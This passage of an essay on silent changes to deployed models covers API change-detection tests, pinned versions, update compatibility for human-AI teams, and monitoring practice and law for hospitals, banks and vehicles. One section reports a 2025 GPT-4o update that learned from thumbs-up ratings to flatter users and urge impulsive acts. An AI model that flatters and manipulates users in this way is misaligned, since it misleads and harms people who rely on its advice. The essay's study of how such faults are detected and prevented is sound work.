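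*DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues for auditors who can run a model's weights locally. For each prompt, the auditor draws one reply from the service and about 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's reply according to the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test can detect a different model even if the provider has served it from the first day, which a comparison over time would miss. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to generated text and suggests that developers use community-run observatories to share the cost of collecting it.

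A test for model changes must be cheap enough to run often, because one that runs once a year gives little warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that requests less text but more information about each token (a word or part of a word). Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. About 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records these values.

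The values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The method therefore repeats the request and compares averages:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of tokens seen. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 this week, S is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2. To judge whether a difference this large could be due to chance, a program pools the readings from both weeks, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a split gives an S of at least 0.2.

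The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The table compares it with a maximum mean discrepancy test and with 100 algebra questions. AUROC measures how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones. The cost is for hourly monitoring at the prices of GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
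| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.670 | $146 |

They then checked 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one for every five services. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

No one has confirmed the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply when the researchers asked about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test responds to new software or hardware as well as to new weights. One alarm probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, and two came from free services whose paid versions changed too. But the researchers probably missed smaller changes, because they counted only jumps of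 at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

Most services do not return probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If only two tokens compete, the probability of the leading one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead over the other token in the model's internal scores, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. With a tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose that an update gives one of them a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough. If the token had led by 1 from the start, it would have appeared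 every time both before and after the update.

The method finds near-ties by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose replies differ. The researchers tried it on 131 services and easily found suitable inputs for most. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the replies.

A customer can repeat a harmless question every hour and see the result at once, unlike a lender that makes risky loans to test its model. This cheap test can detect that the replies have changed but not whether they are worse, so Chauvin and his co-authors recommend using it to decide when to run a more thorough one.

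### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

Providers know when they change a model, but may not know how the change affects users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

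OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

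That trial was a poor check for this fault because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in both the training and the trial.

After the update reached all users, their feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the problem over a weekend. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also attributes the withdrawal to complaints. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The full rollback was complete roughly five days after the first release.

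OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who had learned to trust ChatGPT's advice that spring had no reason to treat it more cautiously on 25 April. OpenAI's process model was also out of date. The company writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

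### Three faults under unchanged model names

A service can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models. The dates in the table are for Anthropic's own API.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4–16 September, as the repair spread |
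| Stray foreign characters or obvious errors in code appeared in replies | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| The software sometimes failed to consider the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, and two days later it reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

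Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an occasional bad token had little effect on a test score. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and says it will run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, in addition to its checks before release.

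An outside monitor might not have done better at first. While the first fault affected 0.8% of requests, a program that sent one request an hour would have met it about once every five days, and one odd reading in more than a hundred would barely change an average. Thousands of people doing their ordinary work are more likely to detect a rare fault like this, although they take longer to agree on what is wrong.

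The third fault is a case of asynchronous evolution. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and deleted the workaround because they believed they had removed the cause. The new code still needed it, because the workaround had been hiding a second fault in a function that finds likely tokens quickly but only approximately. On Ariane 5, engineers made the opposite mistake and kept a routine that the new rocket no longer needed.

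Public notice also came late for some customers. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, more than two weeks after the code change, according to its log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Willison (2025) notes that the company had previously reported other faults in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

Both reports come from companies explaining their own mistakes after public complaints. A change that nobody complained about would probably not have led to a report, so the reports cannot show how common such changes are. They do show that an unchanged name is weak evidence of an unchanged service. A change may also have a cause other than an engineering decision. The log-probability study lists three occasions in 2025 when users of X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI and one of its founders blamed rogue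 employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

### What a fixed version leaves exposed

Many providers let customers choose a fixed version of a model, usually one with a date in its name, which developers call pinning. The provider announces when it will retire that version, so customers have time to test the replacement. An announced change also gives them an occasion to review their assumptions, as the new rocket did for the engineers of Ariane 5.

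Some evidence suggests that pinned versions can be stable. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they followed, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they tracked from June to December 2025. However, they could have missed small changes because their threshold was strict, and other providers' services changed more often.

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but the servers and software that run it can still change. Anthropic's faults affected customers who kept requesting the same model. Pinned versions are also temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its pinned versions for only a few months and then required developers to switch to newer ones. A customer who waits for the deadline gets all the changes at once, and safeguards designed for the old version may not suit the new one.

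A customer who stays on an old version also misses improvements. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions when a jailbreak prompt disguised them, and the June version answered 31%. A company that pinned the March version to protect its software from the new code format would also have kept the weaker defence against jailbreaks.

A pinned model's knowledge of the world also becomes more outdated over time. If a company pins a coding assistant for a year, what the company's programmers have learned about the assistant stays correct, but the assistant lacks information about recent changes to the libraries they use.

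### A more accurate update that lowers team performance

People who work with a learned system gradually find out when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to this knowledge when an update improves the system's overall accuracy but moves its mistakes elsewhere. They measure the change with a compatibility score:

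C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new one is right on 90, but wrong on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right, so the score is 72/80, or 0.9. The update has halved the errors, from 20 to 10. But a user who had learned exactly where the old version failed might check those 20 cases by hand and accept the rest. That user would have made no errors before the update and would now make eight.

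In the experiment, online workers labelled objects as defective or not with help from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern that workers could discover, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Each worker labelled 150 objects. Halfway through, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time.

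Some workers received an update that only removed errors, and their earnings improved. Others received an update that introduced new errors, and they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

Before the update, a worker who knew that Marvin was wrong about blue squares would accept the other 80 of every 100 answers and earn 320 cents. Suppose that the new Marvin is right about blue squares but wrong about 15 of the other objects. A worker who still follows the old rule now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. In this example, the outdated rule leaves the worker worse off than someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer, who would earn 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

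The effect could be larger or smaller in real work. The workers saw the result of each choice immediately, so they could recover within the game. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict whether patients will return to hospital. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, for whom the doctor had learned to rely on the program. If the program predicts readmission within 30 days, the doctor may need a month or more to see the first evidence of the change. But a doctor also has medical knowledge and might find a prediction implausible. The correct labels in the game were made random to exclude such expertise.

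How easily people recover probably also depends on the new pattern of errors. In the full version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers learned error patterns more easily when the patterns involved fewer features and had no random exceptions. A language model's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users may start with a less exact idea of when it fails, and may take longer to notice that this idea no longer applies.

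Drivers face a version of this problem when a manufacturer updates a driver-assistance system over the air. Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's Autopilot as an example, but they did not study drivers. Their game suggests that drivers might intervene too late on roads where the old software was reliable and the new software is not. A study that measured only drivers' overall rate of intervention could miss this, because drivers might also intervene less often where the update improved the system.

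### Retraining with fewer new errors

Before releasing an update, developers can measure its compatibility with the old model, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second always ranked cases better, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple model of hospital deaths. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Routine retraining rarely increases the amount of data 25-fold, so it might cause fewer new errors of this kind.

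The usual training objective contains nothing to prevent them. It counts an error on a case that the old version got right the same as any other error. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λD

Here L is the ordinary loss. D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the loss on a case that the old version got right counts double. In their tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility could require a much larger drop.

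They also tried a penalty for any difference between the two versions' predictions, which encourages the new version to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. This would be a particularly bad choice after concept drift, when some of the old predictions have become wrong only because the world has changed, and correcting them is the reason for the update. The first penalty avoids this problem if the developer checks the old version against recent outcomes.

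A single penalty for everyone may protect cases that a particular user never sees. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's own cases. In one test, choosing the best personalised method for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The gains varied widely, though, and some methods made the trade-off worse for some users. The developer also has to maintain a separate model for each user, which may be feasible for a few hospital departments but not for a public chatbot.

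The provider of a general-purpose model cannot calculate one compatibility score for all its customers, since they use it for different tasks. A customer can calculate its own by saving cases that the old version handled correctly and running the new version on them. In the 2023 results, GPT-4's March version solved 26 of the 50 problems and the June version solved 5, so for software that ran the programs exactly as delivered, the score could not have been higher than 5/26, or 0.19. A few lines of code to strip out the extra marks would have raised the June version's total to 35, but the customer first had to find out that the format had changed.

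## What STAMP requires of monitoring and retraining, compared with practice and law

A customer can detect changes in a model by rerunning saved test cases, but this doesn't reveal changes in the world. Leveson's account of how process models go wrong covers both kinds of change. She developed it for conventional controllers, so applying it to learned ones takes some interpretation, but each cause of error suggests a fairly definite duty for the people who monitor and retrain a model.

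### Duties that follow from the causes of error

Developers should record what they assumed when they chose the training data, because some process models are wrong from the start and nobody can check an assumption they do not know about. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives an example from TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The specification requires TCAS to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, and it records the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would go no higher over the next 20 years. An engineer who read it two decades later would know that the assumption needed checking.

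A similar record for a sepsis model would include the hospitals and dates in the training data, how staff diagnosed sepsis, and which treatments were usual. It would need more than the dates because the age of the data doesn't show what has to stay the same for the model to keep working.

Because feedback can be missing, the team's second duty is to find a source of evidence for every assumption that matters to safety. Evidence for an assumption about how inputs relate to outcomes has to include outcomes, since a test on inputs alone cannot detect pure concept drift. It also has to cover cases in which the model did nothing, such as patients who had sepsis but no alert. If the team cannot get such evidence, it at least knows which failures it could not detect and can limit the model's use accordingly.

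A controller can also receive sound feedback and update its process model incorrectly. For a learned controller the update is retraining, so the retraining process needs a hazard analysis of its own. The team is then the controller, and releasing a new version is one of its commands. That command can be unsafe in all four of the ways that STPA lists:

- The team does not release a new version although the old one has become dangerous.
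- It releases a version that creates a hazard, such as an alarm that has learned from patients whom its own alerts saved.
- It releases a version before delayed outcomes have arrived, or before staff know what has changed.
- It ends a staged release too soon, or leaves a temporary fix in place for too long.

An analyst would then ask how each of these could happen. The self-defeating alarm, for example, could result from records that do not show whether an alert came before the treatment. The hospital would therefore need to log its alerts before it first retrains the model.

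Time lags call for limits on what a controller may do while outcomes are pending. If a firm can afford to lose L before it discovers that its model is wrong, and could plausibly lose l on each decision, the number of decisions awaiting outcomes should never exceed

n = L / l

If the house-buying firm can bear a loss of 300,000 and an outdated forecast could cost it 20,000 a house, it should hold no more than 15 unsold houses at once. If each takes four months to resell, it can buy fewer than four a month instead of ten. Houses under contract have to count towards the 15, because a firm may still be completing purchases after it lowers its forecasts, as Zillow was.

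A hospital cannot limit its number of patients in this way, but it can limit what the model decides. Until enough outcomes are known, the hospital might let a new version add a check on a patient but not cancel one.

### Assumption-based leading indicators

Leveson's 2015 paper describes how to build a monitoring programme from recorded assumptions. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or is weakening. Each indicator should include the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. The programme also needs triggers for the planned responses and someone responsible for each check and its follow-up.

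The 1984 chemical release at Bhopal, India, shows why faults must be corrected as well as detected. Staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed an early warning. An audit two years earlier had listed many of the plant's faults, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them. A hospital could make a similar mistake by raising its alert threshold whenever nurses complain, without checking whether the extra alerts were correct.

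The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why each check needs someone responsible for it. The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would follow its instructions when an air traffic controller gave conflicting ones, and that airlines would train them to do so. At the airline involved, the training assumption had long been false. Apparently, either nobody was responsible for checking it or those responsible did not check. Leveson adds that the person responsible may need to be independent of managers who have costs or schedules to protect. She also recommends writing down the response to a warning in advance, because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals.

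Some assumptions do not need regular checks because a design can enforce them. For example, software can refuse to score a child if the model was trained only on data from adults. Other assumptions are at risk only when a foreseeable event occurs, such as the arrival of new laboratory equipment. Leveson calls these events signposts, and a team can plan for them.

Engineers often decide which assumptions deserve attention by estimating how likely each is to fail. Because Leveson distrusts early probability estimates, she prefers to ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and then to rank it by the severity of the resulting hazard. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, for example, the assumed rate of battery failure was one in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

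The table applies her method to an imaginary hospital with a sepsis alarm. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Check | Threshold | Owner | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third of alerts are correct | Review the charts of 60 alerted patients each week | 12 or fewer correct | Senior sepsis physician | Nurses confirm alerts before calling the sepsis team, and the physician decides within two days whether to pause them |
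| The model warns of most sepsis cases | Review all sepsis cases each month for an earlier alert | Fewer than half had one | Patient safety office | Nurses screen every patient by hand |
| Staff can answer an alert within 30 minutes | Calculate response times daily | More than one in five late | Director of nursing | Add staff, or review what a higher alert threshold would miss |
| Laboratory results mean what they meant in training | Review each planned change to tests, equipment or codes | Any change that affects an input | Laboratory manager | Compare old and new results before the model uses the new ones |

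The sample of 60 charts is large enough to be useful. When a third of alerts are correct, the rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If that share falls to a sixth, the rule detects the drop in about 80% of weeks.

In April 2020, a chart review like the one in the table could have shown the University of Michigan's committee whether the additional sepsis alerts were correct, once doctors had settled the diagnoses. But perhaps nobody had time then to read 60 charts a week. The plan should therefore treat a missed review as a failed check and state what the hospital will do until reviews resume.

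Drift monitoring usually starts with whatever statistics the system already produces, rather than with hazards. The machine-learning engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) commonly put alerts on every input and prediction, checking, for instance, that values fell within set bounds and that not too many were missing. If a hospital team tests each of its model's 80 inputs weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect four false alarms a week. The alarms also don't identify a hazard or specify a response.

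Collecting more statistics does not solve this problem. Leveson reports that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and that none helped predict the accident.

The two approaches detect different failures. Tests on inputs would probably detect a new laboratory code, but not that nurses are too busy to answer alerts. The tests could also reveal a sudden rise in the number of young patients, which no row of the table mentions. A hospital that can afford both approaches therefore has reason to use both, and to investigate an unexplained drift alarm as a possible sign of an assumption it forgot to record.

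### What hospitals do

American hospitals often evaluate their predictive models, but the published figures depend on how researchers count. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Of these, 61% evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, reports that better-funded hospitals with their own models were more likely to evaluate for both accuracy and bias.

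*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures for the same 2023 survey, 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The difference is probably because these totals include hospitals that evaluated only some or a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models gives 63% and 44%, very close to Nong's figures.

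By 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Monitoring after a model goes into use is closer to what STAMP requires, and the 2024 survey was the first to cover it. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 58% monitored or re-evaluated all or most of them and 20% some or a few. At another 18%, the respondent did not know whether anyone checked the models, although each hospital had invited the person who knew most about its health technology to answer.

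The 2024 figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals responded. The figures also don't show how often a hospital checked, whether it compared predictions with outcomes, or whether it would have acted on a bad result, so one accuracy report a year could count as monitoring.

At 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating the models, and at a quarter there were four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each provide a line of defence. Shared responsibility could also create what Leveson calls a coordination risk, in which each group assumes that another is doing the work, as the groups testing the launcher's flight software did before the loss of the Milstar satellite. The survey cannot show which outcome is more common, because it counted the groups but did not record their specific tasks.

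Hospitals also depend on software suppliers. 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. The supplier can't check the assumptions it made in training without the hospital's patient outcomes, and the hospital can't check them without knowing what they were. A contract would therefore need to require the supplier to disclose its assumptions and the hospital to report its outcomes back.

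### What machine-learning engineers report

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, reports that too many false alarms fatigued engineers, who then silenced alerts that might have revealed a real drop in performance. One engineer described colleagues as "getting bombed with these alerts". The problem typically arose when an engineer was on call for a week or two and lacked the specialist knowledge to judge which alerts mattered.

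Silencing an alert cuts off feedback, so the team's process model may continue to show a healthy system. Another engineer's company was building a model to reduce alert fatigue by reporting how often people had ignored each alert. This could save a lot of work, but the new model could also become outdated, because an alert that people rightly ignored last year may be correct this year.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 77% monitored their deployed systems. About 40% said it took three days or more to identify and fix a problem. The most commonly reported difficulties were extra work, including false alarms, and the effort of setting up monitors and choosing thresholds. Only 8% of the reported difficulties concerned poor or unavailable data, such as missing outcomes.

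That figure is surprisingly low, given how much label delay limits a detector. It may be low because many teams never try to collect outcomes. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) and found that only two monitored concept drift. Far more monitored properties that a program can measure immediately, such as response times and changes in inputs. A team that monitors only these will not report trouble obtaining outcomes.

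The survey is not a reliable measure of how common monitoring is, because the researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn messages and a paid panel. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which they cite, found that most deployed models were not monitored. Both results can be true, since someone who monitors one important model may leave ten others unmonitored.

The 2026 review also found that tools automate observation and alerts much more than investigation and response. In the sources it reviewed, monitoring never covered an entire system, from the incoming data to the decisions people make with the results. Many monitoring programmes would therefore not check the assumption that nurses can answer an alert within 30 minutes, although a patient could die if that assumption proved false.

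### Bank model-risk guidance

American bank regulators come closest to requiring a check on whether a model still fits the world, but they do not enforce it directly. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve replaced guidance from 2011 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC, which regulates national banks, adopted the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

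The guidance covers much of what STAMP implies. Banks should document a model's main assumptions and choice of data, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor whether it still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. They should make clear who is responsible for each activity. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, which is similar to the limits needed when labels are delayed.

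The guidance defines risk more narrowly than Leveson does. Model risk means possible financial harm from decisions based on a model, so a bank could follow the guidance closely without tracking the creditworthy applicants it wrongly refuses. Comparing predictions with outcomes will not reveal these applicants either, because of selective labels. The guidance also lists overlays, or manual adjustments, as a possible response to a failing model. It does not call for a separate hazard analysis of them, though Zillow's experience suggests they can become outdated too.

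Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or violates the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on these systems, so more specific guidance may follow.

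### Rules for medical devices, high-risk AI and vehicles

Rules in other fields focus more on changes to the model. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

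Such a plan is close to a hazard analysis of retraining, because the maker has to consider what could go wrong before it updates the model. But the plan is optional and permits updates without requiring them, so a maker can leave an outdated model unchanged without violating it. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but staff may not connect a very sick patient's death with the model's failure to give an alert.

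The EU AI Act addresses both kinds of change. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. A substantial modification requires a new assessment before use. The Act defines this as a change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so most providers do not yet have to meet them.

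Under this definition, drift is not a modification. If a hospital's patients change while the model's weights stay the same, only the monitoring duty can reveal the problem. The Act also requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life, but it does not require a separate indicator, threshold and planned response for each safety-critical assumption. A provider might comply by tracking general performance statistics that do not show whether the assumption whose failure is most likely to cause harm still holds.

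United Nations rules on vehicle software, which the EU and Japan apply, deal most directly with silent updates. A manufacturer must assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approved functions or its safety, keep records of software versions, and tell the owner what the update changes. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or to a safe state.

These duties begin when the manufacturer prepares an update, so they do not help when roads or other drivers' behavior changes and the software stays the same. Telling owners about an update does not ensure they learn where the new version fails. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, workers had to discover the system's new pattern of errors by making mistakes, which is a dangerous way for a driver to learn.

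None of these regimes sets a general limit on how many decisions a system may make while their outcomes are unknown. A regulator could find such a limit hard to write, because the right number depends on how long outcomes take to appear and how much harm is possible. It could instead require each operator to set a limit and justify it.

### Cost, unknown assumptions and missing evidence

Checking assumptions takes staff time. If a clinician needs ten minutes for each chart, the weekly review of 60 sepsis alerts takes ten hours, and that covers only one row of the table. Smaller organisations would find this hardest. In 2024, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in hospital groups. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to evaluate their models.

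Leveson replies that engineers already consider most of these assumptions during design, and need to document them anyway for later changes. Her team listed 250 risks in its analysis of a new safety organisation for the Space Shuttle, but the organisation could handle most of them through design or planned responses, without continual checks. This is more reassuring about the work of documenting assumptions than about chart reviews, which a hospital has to keep paying for.

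Her test for choosing assumptions may also be less selective for a learned model. Almost any relation in medical records could plausibly change within ten years, so asking whether a change is possible would rule out very few assumptions. The choice would then depend mostly on the severity of the hazard. A hospital might reasonably check the few assumptions whose failure could kill someone and rely on ordinary drift tests for the rest.

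A list of assumptions can't include one that nobody thought of. Few analysts would have guessed, for example, that an image classifier was relying on snow in the background. A structured search can still find more than experience alone. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant in which an extension of STPA identified 43 warning signs. Staff were already using only six of them. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. She also recommends investigating every serious incident that no indicator predicted, to find out why the assumption behind it was missing.

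The water-plant trial shows that the method can find new warning signs, but not that these signs prevented any harm. Staff judged which signs were important, and nobody compared the plant with a similar one that used simpler monitoring. Leveson acknowledges that her experience of the method's feasibility is anecdotal and "clearly not scientific proof". More than a decade later, Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) says that scientific evaluations of the STAMP-based tools "are beginning". *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) credits systems approaches with a large fall in accident rates, particularly in aviation. Aviation also improved its aircraft, training and navigation over the same decades, so the fall does not show how much any one method of monitoring contributed.

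The evidence for ordinary monitoring is not much better. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The argument for starting from hazards therefore depends mainly on its reasoning and on accidents in which an unchecked assumption failed.

Researchers could begin to test it without waiting for new accidents. One team could write assumption-based indicators for a hospital model using only documents from before 2020, while another set up standard drift detectors on the same data. Both could then run their monitors on the hospital's records from the pandemic and compare how soon each detected a harmful change, how many false alarms it gave, and how much staff time it needed. This replay could not show whether staff in a busy hospital would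 have followed the planned responses. Testing that would require a trial in working hospitals.
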